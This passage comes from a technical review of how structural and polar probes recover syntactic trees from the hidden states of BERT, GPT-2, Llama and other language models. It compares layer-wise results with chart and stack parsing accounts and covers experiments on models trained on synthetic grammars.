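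### Two scores that can disagree

The undirected attachment score is the percentage of true links that the spanning tree contains. If the probe wrongly linked "barked" to "gate" instead of "dog", it would still score 80% on the example, despite having lost the subject of the sentence. The other score is a rank correlation. For each word, it compares the true and predicted orderings of all the other words by distance, and it is 1 when they match perfectly. Hewitt and Manning reported these results on the Penn Treebank:

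| Word vectors | Undirected attachment | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, initial vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo, initial vectors plus an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

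The untrained baseline layer mixes information between words at random and still reaches a correlation of 0.73, so a value of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. Training nevertheless raises the attachment score of ELMo's first layer by 17 points. The probe's accuracy stopped improving once B mapped the hidden states to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 or 1,024.

Attachment score and rank correlation test different claims. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the structural probe's matrix but trained it as a parser. Their loss was the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree, so it reaches zero when the true tree is the shortest. The matrix can achieve this by placing linked words near each other and all others far apart, without predicting any longer distance correctly. On the last layer of multilingual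 BERT, this parser scored higher than the structural probe on attachment in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but lower on rank correlation in all nine.

A high attachment score therefore shows that a probe can read which pairs of words are linked, much like the pairwise attachments that the MLP action probe reads from GPT-2. Only the correlation measures whether the geometry encodes the syntactic distance between every pair of words, which is Hewitt and Manning's stronger hypothesis. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively preferred the attachment score because parsing researchers understand it well.

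### How "went" redraws the tree

Before they built their parser-action probes, Eisape and colleagues applied the structural probe to GPT-2. GPT-2 XL reached a rank correlation of 0.85, the same as BERT-base. This is surprising for an autoregressive model, because the distance between two words can depend on words that come later, and GPT-2 cannot revise its earlier states.

"Even though the band left the party went on" is such a case. Up to "party", the spanning tree links "party" to "left" as its object. In the correct tree for the whole sentence, both words depend on "went", so they are two edges apart instead of one. The vectors for "left" and "party" stay the same throughout, so the distance between them does too. Yet after "went", the probe recovers the correct tree.

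A new word can change the links between earlier words because the spanning tree depends on which other links are available. If the probe puts "left" and "party" at a distance of 1.6, the tree has to include that link as long as no chain of shorter links joins them. If "went" then arrives at a distance of 1 from each, the three words form a triangle. A tree can use only two of its sides, so the program drops the longest, which is the link between "left" and "party". (These distances are invented, but Eisape and colleagues report that "went" was closer to "party" than "left" was.) An intermediate distance between the first two words is thus compatible with both readings, and the next word's vector determines which one the tree shows.

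Eisape and colleagues proposed that GPT-2's early vectors keep some uncertainty that later vectors can use, which would allow it to reanalyse a sentence without rewriting the early ones. But the program that computes the spanning tree, not GPT-2, deletes the old link. GPT-2 only has to give "went" a vector close to those of its subject and of the verb in the subordinate clause, and it could do so without recording that "party" was once an object or has stopped being one.

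### What a spanning tree leaves out

Eisape and colleagues moved on to other probes because the distances are not probabilities and a spanning tree can't represent open phrases. In the prefix "the dog near the", for example, the head of the second "the" is "gate", which has not arrived yet. A stack parser keeps this "the" as a separate item until its head arrives, but a spanning tree must connect every word, so it wrongly links this "the" to one of the first three words. Their geometric action probe avoids this by adding a threshold beyond which the parser waits.

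The missing probabilities matter more for the chart account. A chart can assign separate weights to "saw him" and "him with the binoculars", whereas the minimum spanning tree is a single analysis. Eisape and colleagues note that one could convert the total length of each possible tree into a probability, with shorter trees more probable. But nothing in the probe's training would make those probabilities match a grammar's.

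Dependency trees also contain only part of the information in a chart. Arps and colleagues calculated that 54% of constituents appear in the dependency trees, and that 97% of the word groups covered by dependency subtrees are constituents. A probe that recovered every dependency link and its direction would therefore find few false constituents, but it would miss nearly half of the true ones and wouldn't give phrase labels for the ones it found. It would do worse without the directions, because which words are below a given word depends on where the root is.

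Some papers use "syntactic distance" for something else. In the version that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2018, there is one number for each boundary between adjacent words, and a larger number means that the words meet higher up in the constituency tree. One way to assign the numbers is to use the height of the smallest constituent that contains both words:

| Boundary | Height of smallest shared constituent | Dependency distance |
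|---|---|---|
| the / dog | 1 | 1 |
| dog / near | 3 | 1 |
| near / the | 2 | 2 |
| the / gate | 1 | 1 |
| gate / barked | 4 | 3 |

Splitting the sentence at the largest height, then splitting each part the same way, recovers the constituency tree, as splitting at the lowest count did with the labels of Vilares and colleagues. The same procedure applied to the dependency distances goes wrong at the second split, which produces "the dog near" and "the gate".

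*Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling* (2020) trains a language model on constituency-based distances as an extra task. The resulting trees scored 61.3 F1 and were more accurate for small constituents than for most larger ones. This kind of result concerns spans more directly than the structural probe does, but like those per-word labels, it doesn't distinguish a chart from a stack.

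Even dependency distance varies with the annotation scheme. Under Universal Dependencies (UD), a multilingual scheme, "gate" attaches directly to "dog", and its distance from "barked" falls from three to two. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compared UD with SUD, a variant in which function words such as prepositions are heads. Probes on BERT and ELMo generally recovered the UD trees better. Fully trained parsers also did slightly better on UD, so part of UD's advantage may come from the trees rather than the models. Hewitt and Manning saw some advantage in using distance when schemes differ, because changing a head often changes the distance between two words by only about one edge and leaves the tree's overall shape intact.

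### Adding direction and type

The structural probe does not distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", since both have the same links. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a polar probe, which also uses a single matrix B. The squared length of the difference vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ) still gives the distance, while the vector's direction gives the type of relation, such as subject or object. Swapping the head and the dependent reverses the vector, so its sign identifies the head.

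To train the probe, they added a second loss to Hewitt and Manning's:

average over pairs of links of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

Here s and s′ are the difference vectors of two links, and t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The loss makes links of the same type parallel and links of different types perpendicular. The trained probe then compares each new link with the average direction for each type.

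The labelled attachment score counts a link only if its type and direction are also right. It was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. The polar probe scored 95% on a test of whether links of the same type point in more similar directions than links of different types. The structural probe scored 74%, and a polar probe on a model with random weights scored 50%, which is chance. The raw hidden states scored 80% without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this is because words with the same part of speech already cluster together, so a link from a noun to a verb has a typical direction whatever the sentence.

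The polar probe fills one gap in the structural probe, but it labels grammatical relations between words, not phrase types. Like the structural probe, it outputs one complete tree and no alternative analyses.

The same geometry also appears for structures that a parser would not build. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, described family trees, metro maps, spatial layouts and other small networks to Llama-3-8B, giving the relations in random order. They then listed the people or stations in a fixed order and applied the probe to the words in that list, so that closeness in the text couldn't reveal the relations. The rank correlation for distance peaked at about 0.80, and was near zero with random weights. If language models use distance and direction to represent many kinds of relation, then finding syntactic relations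 in that format is not evidence of a parsing algorithm. The model may only have computed which words go together and stored the result in the format it uses for other relations.

### Long links and varied heads

Probe scores differ widely between syntactic links, which average scores don't show. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural and polar probes on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, first on ordinary text and then on 80,000 sentences generated from templates. The templates varied the number of words between subject and verb, the depth of nesting and the presence of distracting nouns.

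Accuracy was lower for linked words that were further apart in the sentence or deeper in the tree. In simple sentences with adverbs as filler, such as "the mouse quickly and silently moves", a three-word gap between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the deepest links in ordinary text, the probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words made little difference, and Diego-Simón and colleagues took this as a hint that the probes should cope better with nonsense than with long sentences. The drop that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found with made-up words is a reason to treat that inference with caution.

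In sentences like "the dog near the gate barked", where just one prepositional phrase separates subject and verb, the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and most of its parses were wrong. It did worse when both nouns were singular or both plural, and worse still when the verb didn't agree with its subject. BERT-large, which uses context on both sides, was somewhat less affected. An earlier blog post about the structural probe, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, had shown that subject and verb stayed close in BERT-large in four sentences with up to several intervening nouns, but those were illustrations, and other links in the same trees were wrong.

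A stack and a chart would both link "barked" to "dog" in these sentences. The stack test suggested earlier depends on this choice between the subject and a nearer noun, which is where the distance probe is least reliable. The probe's errors don't show that the models misparse such simple sentences, though the models may make some of the errors themselves. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards neighbours, and that a linear map will distort any encoding that isn't linear.

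Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, examined why some grammatical relations are easier to recover than others. They trained structural probes on five models using the Penn Treebank and calculated a separate attachment score for each of 42 relations. The overall scores at each model's best layer were similar: 81.5% for BERT-base, 77.6% for the smallest GPT-2 and 78.3% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

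The scores for single relations varied far more. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries ("was eaten") were near the top. Adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were near the bottom, although the treebank has almost as many of them as of passive auxiliaries. For BERT-base, three properties of a relation together explained 74% of the variation:

- The mean logarithm of the number of words between head and dependent. Doubling every distance lowers the expected score by about 17 percentage points.
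- The spread of those logarithms. At the same mean, a wider spread goes with a higher score.
- The diversity of the words that act as head. Each extra bit lowers the expected score by about 8 points.

The measure of diversity is an entropy that allows for similar words:

H = −Σₓ p(x) · log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) · p(y)

p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. For two equally common heads, H is 1 bit if they are unrelated and 0 if they are interchangeable. All three effects had the same sign in all five models, though the effect of spread was not statistically significant in one.

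A grammar rule for attaching a subject to its verb applies to any verb, so a parser's record of the link should not depend on how varied verbs are. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the entropy effect as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. The effect may also come from the probe, since one matrix has to bring dependents close to every kind of head, and that gets harder as the heads spread out. The effect of word distance is ambiguous too, because conventional parsers also make more mistakes on long links. Given both effects, an overall attachment score can't be treated as the rate at which a model applies general rules.

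As a check, Vigneaux and colleagues ran the same analysis on a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. The attachment score peaked at 9.3%, and the effect of word distance disappeared. The treebank and knowledge of which words occur together are therefore not enough to produce the probe's usual scores. But a model trained without word order is an extreme baseline. Linking each word to the next scores 48.9% on the same treebank, so much of the drop may come from losing word order rather than syntax as such.

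### When equal distances come out unequal

The shifts that Chen and Chin found in 13 autoregressive models raise a different problem, because the probe's output changed while the correct distance stayed the same. They trained a probe for every layer of each model on UD trees, then applied it to 1,000 sets of questions, each made up of a question like "What did she see him eat?" and two variants. They confirmed with an automatic parser that the distance between the pronoun and the verb after it was constant in 98.8% of the sets.

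Word distance could explain why "him to eat" came out longer than "him eat", since "to" intervenes, but not why "he ate" came out shorter than "him eat", since the two words are adjacent in both. The main verb's meaning could also have caused the differences, so Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?", which share the verb "expect". The infinitive still gave the longer distance in all 13 models, typically by 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where one edge should count as 1.

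A structural probe learns to predict only dependency distance, but its output can also reflect anything else that brings two words together in the hidden states. Some of this may be syntax that dependency trees omit, which is how Chen and Chin interpret it, so the probe's scores can understate what a model encodes. This also affects the recovered trees. When two candidate links have similar lengths, a shift of 0.3 can decide which of them enters the spanning tree, and the attachment score will count an error even though the model may have represented the relation correctly.

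Chen and Chin cite a 2025 study of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that structural-probe accuracy did not predict how well a model distinguished grammatical sentences from minimally different ungrammatical ones.

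## Where in the layers each kind of structure appears

If a language model builds syntax step by step, its layers may show the order of the steps, which could help determine whether it uses a stack or a chart. With one step per layer, a chart would complete short phrases before long ones, while a stack would process the sentence from left to right. Pretrained models follow neither order exactly, and the layer a study reports for a structure depends partly on how the study measures depth.

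### From probe scores to layers

The most direct method is to train a separate probe on each layer and report the best one, as Hewitt and Manning did. According to *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), this can mislead because several layers may each contain part of the information about a phrase, and because a later layer may discard what an earlier one contained.

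They therefore gave each probe a learned mix of layers. For word i, the mix of everything up to layer ℓ is

m(i, ℓ) = γ · Σ over k from 0 to ℓ of wₖ · h(i, k)

Here h(i, k) is the word's hidden state after layer k, and h(i, 0) is its initial vector. The weights wₖ are positive and sum to one, and γ scales the result. The probe learns the weights and γ. The first probe receives only layer 0, the next receives layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top layer L.

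If S(ℓ) is the score of the probe that receives layers 0 to ℓ, the gain from layer ℓ is S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1). The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

E = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / Σ [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)], with both sums over ℓ from 1 to L

Suppose the scores at layers 0 to 3 are 40, 55, 75 and 80. The gains are 15, 20 and 5, so the expected layer is (1·15 + 2·20 + 3·5) / 40 = 1.75.

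The measure does not reflect how high the scores are. Scores of 80, 83, 87 and 88 also give 1.75, although the initial word vectors alone provide most of the accuracy.

The mixing weights of a probe that receives every layer give another measure of depth. Their centre of gravity, Σ ℓ · w_ℓ, is the average layer that the probe relies on. This measure and the gains can point to different layers in the same model. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, Tenney and colleagues found that the gains on many tasks were highest in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that a probe can label many examples correctly from shallow clues in the early layers, while harder examples need later ones. The layer at which constituents appear in BERT-large therefore depends on the measure.

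Even a simple property may be encoded in more than one layer. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, studied a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT and found part-of-speech information in different parts of the network. They suggest combining layers instead of picking the best one.

### Phrase labels in BERT and RoBERTa

Tenney and colleagues found the same order in BERT on both of their measures: parts of speech, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. This order doesn't establish that BERT builds phrases before it links words, because their edge probe is given the constituents and only has to label them, and because the constituents and dependencies came from different treebanks.

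The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it, and later layers can change an earlier classification. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "Toronto" as a city. They reclassified it as a sports team only in later layers, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

Arps and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer to predict the label of the smallest phrase containing two given words. Accuracy was highest at layers 4 and 5 in RoBERTa and layers 6 to 8 in BERT, both of which have 12 layers. The probes on these layers were more accurate than a probe that received all the layers at once. Accuracy fell in the last layers, which they attribute to the influence of the pretraining objective.

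The treebank, task and type of probe were the same for both models, so the gap between their peak layers is due to the models alone. Hewitt and Manning recovered dependency distances best from layer 7 of BERT-base, which is within the range for phrase labels. The peak layer differed more between models than between kinds of syntax.

Arps and colleagues also ranked individual components of the hidden states by how much they helped to identify each label. The highest layers mattered less for S than for NP, even though S usually covers a long stretch of words. They suggest that this may be because noun phrases are so varied in structure. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that longer spans appear in higher layers, because the ranking was unreliable for this task, with randomly chosen components sometimes doing better than the top-ranked ones.

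### Small phrases and clauses

*Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tests the order more directly, by computing separate expected layers for different parts of the same tree. In "the concert caused a major stir", the parts are:

- the subject phrase, with the link between "the" and "concert"
- the object phrase, with the links from "a" and "major" to "stir"
- the clause structure, with the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir"

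Someya and colleagues took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and parsed them automatically. For each layer, they trained a structural probe on the mix of all layers up to that layer and built a spanning tree for the whole sentence. They scored each part by the share of its links that the tree contained.

In BERT-base and BERT-large, clause structure had a higher expected layer than smaller phrases in all four sentence types studied. In GPT-2 small and medium, both had about the same expected layer.

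Someya and colleagues then asked whether the layer where clause structure forms matters for subject-verb agreement. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "the senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base gave the correct version a higher score in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. Clause structure formed in earlier layers in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but in later layers in BERT-large's failures. Someya and colleagues conclude that there may be an optimal range of layers for forming clause structure.

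The evidence for this is weak because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models give opposite results. The error bars show variation between training runs of the probe, not between sentences. The paper's example failures are also odd illustrations of a subject and verb linked at the wrong time. In "the consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so a model that linked the verb to the wrong noun would still choose "avoid".

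### Parser actions in GPT-2 and Pythia-70m

The layer curves for parser actions are flatter. Eisape and colleagues plotted their GPT-2 results by layer but drew no conclusions about where in the network parsing happens. Hanna and Mueller point out in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that performance drops in the last layer.

Hanna and Mueller trained the same MLP action probe on each of Pythia-70m's six layers. They gave it the verb and the last noun of ambiguous prefixes. For "after the politician signed the bill", the probe favoured a link between "signed" and "bill". For "the guitarist knew the song", it favoured no link, as if "the song" began a new clause. These preferences held in every layer except the last, and the probe always gave the other reading some probability. In the last layer, the attachment score fell further than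 in GPT-2, and the probe could no longer identify which word was the head.

A preference that is already present in the earliest layers may not come from parsing. "Signed" often takes an object and "knew" often takes a clause, so a probe with three layers of its own could learn much of the difference from the verbs.

With another method, Hanna and Mueller found similar distinctions in later layers of the same model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. The features in the initial vectors and first two layers mostly detected single words, while features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses were in the upper layers. One of these upper-layer features was active wherever the words so far allowed a subordinate clause to end. A left-to-right parser with either a stack or a prefix chart could use such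 a signal.

### What the order supports

The example from *Derivational Probing* shows what each simple schedule would predict. Suppose a chart handles two-word spans in layer 1, three-word spans in layer 2, and so on, with "a major stir" joined in one step. Suppose also that an arc-standard parser draws one link per layer, in its usual order. Ignoring the full stop, the expected layers would be:

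| Part of the sentence | Chart, one span length per layer | Arc-standard, one link per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject phrase | 1 | 1 |
| Object phrase | 2 | 3.5 |
| Clause structure | 4 | 3.5 |

The arc-standard parser links "concert" to "caused" before it starts on the object phrase, and links "stir" to "caused" after finishing it. The clause therefore has the same average as the object phrase. The clause structure appears last in BERT, which fits the chart better.

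Someya and colleagues compare the order in which BERT builds a tree to arc-standard parsing because both work from the bottom up. An arc-standard parser completes a word's dependents before attaching the word to its head. The researchers say they are not describing a left-to-right process, so the comparison is not evidence that BERT keeps a stack that it updates word by word.

BERT's order only weakly supports a chart, because any model that gathers context gradually could produce it. Links inside small phrases tend to join nearby words, while a verb can be several words from its subject or object. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes are less accurate on long links, so these links may take more layers to become readable. Small phrases also contain many easy links, such as those between determiners and nouns.

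A full chart may not produce the quantity that matters, the marginal probability of each span, in short-to-long order. In the construction of Zhao and colleagues, the model computes inside probabilities from short spans to long ones, then outside probabilities from long spans to short ones. For a six-word sentence, it can compute the marginal of a five-word span after layer 7, but not that of a two-word span until layer 10. Probing for marginals would therefore show the reverse of BERT's order, while probing for inside probabilities would show the same order as BERT.

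GPT-2's profile fits neither column of the table, since both put the subject phrase well before the clause. GPT-2 could still use a stack that takes many actions in each layer, or a chart that combines several span lengths at once. Its lack of right context may also flatten the profile. BERT can adjust the vectors of both "concert" and "caused" after combining information from the two. In GPT-2, the vector for "concert" can't change in response to "caused", so the verb's vector alone has to encode the link.

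### Layer roles in recent models

Work on newer autoregressive models also singles out the middle layers, but doesn't show that they build phrases from short to long. In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B without using parse trees. In each layer, they linked every token to the earlier token with the closest hidden state, which produces a tree. They then measured what share of the tree's connected four-token groups were consecutive in the text. For seven tokens, the share is 1 if each token links to the one just before it, and 1 in 20 if they all link to the first.

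The share rose towards the middle layers and fell in the higher ones. Groups of three and five tokens followed a similar pattern, so there was no clear progression from small to large groups across layers. During the training of OLMo 2 7B, however, small groups became detectable at earlier checkpoints than large ones. Sakajo and colleagues did not compare the groups with linguistic phrases, so "dog near the gate" would count as much as "near the gate".

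*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) used structural probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after training them with added information from parse trees, keeping the treebank, type of tree and probe settings the same throughout. The added syntax improved attachment scores mainly in the lower and upper layers, possibly because the middle layers already contained most of what the probe could recover.

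The layer where a probe works best may also differ from the layer where the model's own output step can read the same information. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested this on seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families, using sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. At each layer, they trained linear probes to identify who was to leave. They also applied the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final hidden state into word scores, directly to that layer's state.

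In instruction-tuned models, a probe could read the information roughly ten layers before the output matrix could. Probe accuracy may therefore peak well before the information is in a form the model can use for its output. In the Qwen3 models, probe accuracy stayed high through the final layers, unlike in Pythia-70m.

The exact gap is uncertain because Lu and colleagues had only 48 test items, so one item changes accuracy by about two percentage points. They also point out that training does not require intermediate states to suit the output matrix. The matrix may therefore give a poor reading of information that is present but in a different format.

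### Why the peaks don't line up

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers. The 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was easiest to recover most often found it was in the middle layers. But the studies defined "middle" and "upper" differently, and they usually described syntax as stronger in some layers rather than confined to them. Only 13% of the 337 articles compared masked and autoregressive models.

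The main profiles for pretrained models show how little the studies have in common:

| Study | Model | Target | Measure of depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT-base | Dependency distance | Separate probes | Best attachment score at layer 7 |
| Arps and colleagues | BERT | Label of shared phrase | Separate probes | Best at layers 6–8 |
| Arps and colleagues | RoBERTa | Label of shared phrase | Separate probes | Best at layers 4–5 |
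| Tenney and colleagues | BERT-large | Several labelling tasks | Cumulative gains | Often highest in layers 1–7 |
| Tenney and colleagues | BERT-large | Several labelling tasks | Mixing weights | Concentrated in layers 9–20 |
| Someya and colleagues | BERT-base and BERT-large | Dependency links | Expected layer | Small phrases before clauses |
| Someya and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium | Dependency links | Expected layer | Both at about the same depth |
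| Hanna and Mueller | Pythia-70m | Parser action | Separate probes | Similar preferences until the last layer |

Suppose a stack probe peaked at layer 4 in one study and a span probe at layer 7 in another. The gap might arise just because the stack labels are easier to guess from nearby words. It could also come from differences between the models, as BERT and RoBERTa differ even on identical labels. Probe size could matter too, because a larger probe can combine clues itself and so may succeed at a layer where a linear probe still fails.

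Cumulative mixing of layers changes how probe scores vary with depth. If a model discards information after layer 5, probes trained on single later layers score lower, but a probe trained on a mix of layers 0 to 8 can still use layer 5. Accordingly, Someya and colleagues found no late decline in BERT's overall attachment score. Scores also depend on right context, since BERT's states can reflect later words but GPT-2's cannot.

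### A matched comparison

A fair test would probe one autoregressive model for both kinds of structure, using one constituency treebank. For each earlier word i and current word t, the probes would answer different questions:

- Stack: is a phrase that began at word i still open when word t arrives, and what is its label?
- Span: did a phrase that began at word i end at the word just before t, and what is its label?

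When the model reads "barked" in "the dog near the gate barked", the S that began at word 1 is still open, while the NP and PP that began at words 1 and 3 have just ended. Probing one word after a constituent might have ended therefore gives the model enough information, in most cases, to tell whether it did. Where the prefix is still ambiguous, the probe's targets should be probabilities from a prefix chart.

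Both probes should be linear and receive the hidden states at the same three word positions, i, t − 1 and t. They should have the same number of training examples and similar proportions of each answer. Each also needs a control task of similar difficulty and baselines that use initial word vectors and random weights. A second version could give both probes only the state at t, to test whether that state contains the whole stack.

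The researchers should report separate probes and cumulative mixes for every layer, broken down by span length and position in the sentence. Ordinary text confounds the two, because a long phrase can't end near the start of a sentence. A balanced test set would separate the simplest schedules:

| Phrase | Chart, one span length per layer | Stack, one action per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Short, near the start | Early | Early |
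| Short, near the end | Early | Late |
| Long, starting at the first word | Late | Fairly early |
| Long, near the end | Late | Late |

The test set should also vary the distance between linked words while keeping phrase length the same. "Friends of friends of friends" and "the very old grey dog" both have five words. In the first, every link joins neighbouring words, but in the second, "the" is four words from "dog". A chart that fills in spans by length would finish both phrases in the same layer. If long links alone caused the delay, the second phrase should finish in a later layer.

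Researchers have so far published only parts of this comparison. Tenney and colleagues used the same probe design for constituents and dependencies, but on a masked model and with different treebanks. Someya and colleagues applied one method to BERT and GPT-2, but only to dependency links. Hanna and Mueller come closest for the parser's stack, with action probes for every layer of an autoregressive model. Adding span probes to their setup would be a useful first step, although with only six layers it would be hard to distinguish different patterns of where each structure appears.

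## Experiments on models trained on known grammars

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by writing a grammar and training a language model only on strings generated from it. They then know the correct tree for every string, the stack that any given parser would hold after each symbol, and the exact probability of every labelled span. Word meaning can't help the probe, because such a grammar doesn't make "dog" a likelier subject of "bark" than "gate". Most experiments so far have probed for phrases, and a few for stack depth. None of those below looked for both a stack and a chart in the same model.

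### Phrase labels in strings of hundreds of symbols

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars that are hard to parse. The trees of their main grammars have seven levels, from a single root to the visible symbols, and each symbol above the bottom level expands into two or three symbols of the next level. In the hardest grammar, half of the strings are longer than 247 symbols. It has only three distinct symbols at each level below the root, so many short stretches fit several rules. In one of the grammars, "3 3 1" is a phrase of type 8, but "3 3" is also a phrase of type 9, and the "1" could start the next phrase.

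They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next symbol, using about 4.9 billion symbols of newly generated text. They then trained a probe to label, for each symbol in a string, the phrases that contain it:

G(i) = Σ over r from 1 to 16, Σ over positions k of w(r, i, k) · fᵣ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the hidden state at position k, each fᵣ is a linear map, and G(i) gives the scores for the labels at position i. The weights w depend on the positions i and k but not on the symbols there, so the probe is still linear in the hidden states.

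For the hardest grammar, the accuracies at the last layer were:

| Level of phrase | Standard GPT | GPT, relative positions | GPT, fixed attention | DeBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (smallest phrases) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

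DeBERTa is a masked model. The second GPT column is for a model whose attention takes into account how far apart two symbols are.

This probe reads the whole string, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the labels. A second version reads only the hidden state at one position, or that state and its two neighbours. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this version, applied at a phrase's last symbol, labelled the phrase accurately in the GPT models. DeBERTa did not store the labels of the largest phrases there.

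The probes could also predict whether a phrase ended at a given symbol. For the standard GPT, accuracy was at least 98.3% at every level, but training added little to some of these scores. Few symbols end a phrase at levels near the root, so probes on a model with random weights already reached 99.4% at level 2, compared with 99.7% for the trained model. The clearest gain was at level 5, where training raised accuracy from 85.6% to 98.3%.

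One would expect labels at phrase ends from a chart parser like Earley's, but equally from a bottom-up stack parser, because it creates each phrase when it reaches the phrase's last word.

The labels of larger phrases became readable only in later layers and took longer to learn. After 2,500 training steps, the probe labelled the smallest phrases with 99.5% accuracy but did no better than the random-weights baseline on the two levels nearest the root. Neither of the simplest schedules in the previous section can explain the order across layers, because a chart that handled one span length per layer, or a stack that took one action per layer, would need hundreds of layers for these strings, and the models have 12.

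### Attention between phrase ends

Attention heads often favour symbols at a particular distance, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance. In the attention that remained, symbols at phrase ends attended most to other phrase ends, especially the nearest ones at each level of the tree.

They compare this to dynamic programming, which builds each chart entry from shorter ones. In "the dog near the gate barked", a model that stores phrases at their last words would have NP[1,2] at "dog" and PP[3,5] at "gate". To build NP[1,5] at "gate", it must retrieve the shorter NP from "dog", the nearest phrase end before the PP.

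But a bottom-up stack parser needs the same information. Once it has built the PP, its stack holds NP[1,2] and PP[3,5], and its next action combines them. If the parser stores each item at its last word, it too has to retrieve the NP from "dog". The attention pattern is therefore evidence that the models combine neighbouring phrases, but not that they use a chart rather than a stack.

The models may not need this pattern. In the fixed-attention version, each head averages over a set number of preceding symbols, whatever they are, so it can't pick out phrase ends. Yet the probe recovered phrase labels from this version about as well as from the model with relative positions. The fixed-attention model has somewhat wider vectors, which may help. It also matched the hardest grammar's next-symbol probabilities more closely than the standard GPT, though less closely than the model with relative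 positions. In the 2025 version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention "surprisingly effective".

### English-like text without the meaning

To get closer to English, Zhao and colleagues generated text from a probabilistic grammar learned from the Penn Treebank. They trained masked models with RoBERTa's design on this text, then probed the models for parse trees using per-word depth changes like those of Vilares and colleagues.

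They tested the probes in three ways, always on models trained only on the artificial text. The unlabelled F1 scores, averaged over sentences, were:

| Model and probe | Artificial text | Treebank | Probe trained on artificial text, tested on treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, linear probe | 71.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| 12 layers, two-layer probe | 73.7 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| 1 layer, linear probe | 63.2 | 63.0 | 58.0 |

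On the artificial text, the inside-outside algorithm itself scored 81.6 with the true grammar. It can't reach 100 because some sentences have several plausible trees, and the algorithm doesn't always pick the one that generated the sentence. The initial word vectors scored below 41 in every setting.

In the last column, neither the model nor the probe had learned from real English sentences, yet the probe still recovered much of the structure of treebank sentences. This strengthens the evidence from Arps and colleagues that masked models can encode phrase structure without relying on meaning.

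However, the one-layer model scored only about eight points below the 12-layer model on artificial text. The inside-outside construction that Zhao and colleagues describe needs far more than one layer, so a fairly good tree score is weak evidence that a model runs the inside-outside algorithm.

They also measured selectivity, using a control task that gave each word type a random label of −1, 0 or 1. For the linear probe on the 12-layer model, the accuracies on treebank sentences were:

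| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vectors | 60.6 | 75.8 | −15.2 |
| Layer 3 | 79.6 | 62.6 | 17.0 |
| Layer 6 | 80.3 | 60.8 | 19.5 |
| Layer 12 | 79.9 | 60.8 | 19.1 |

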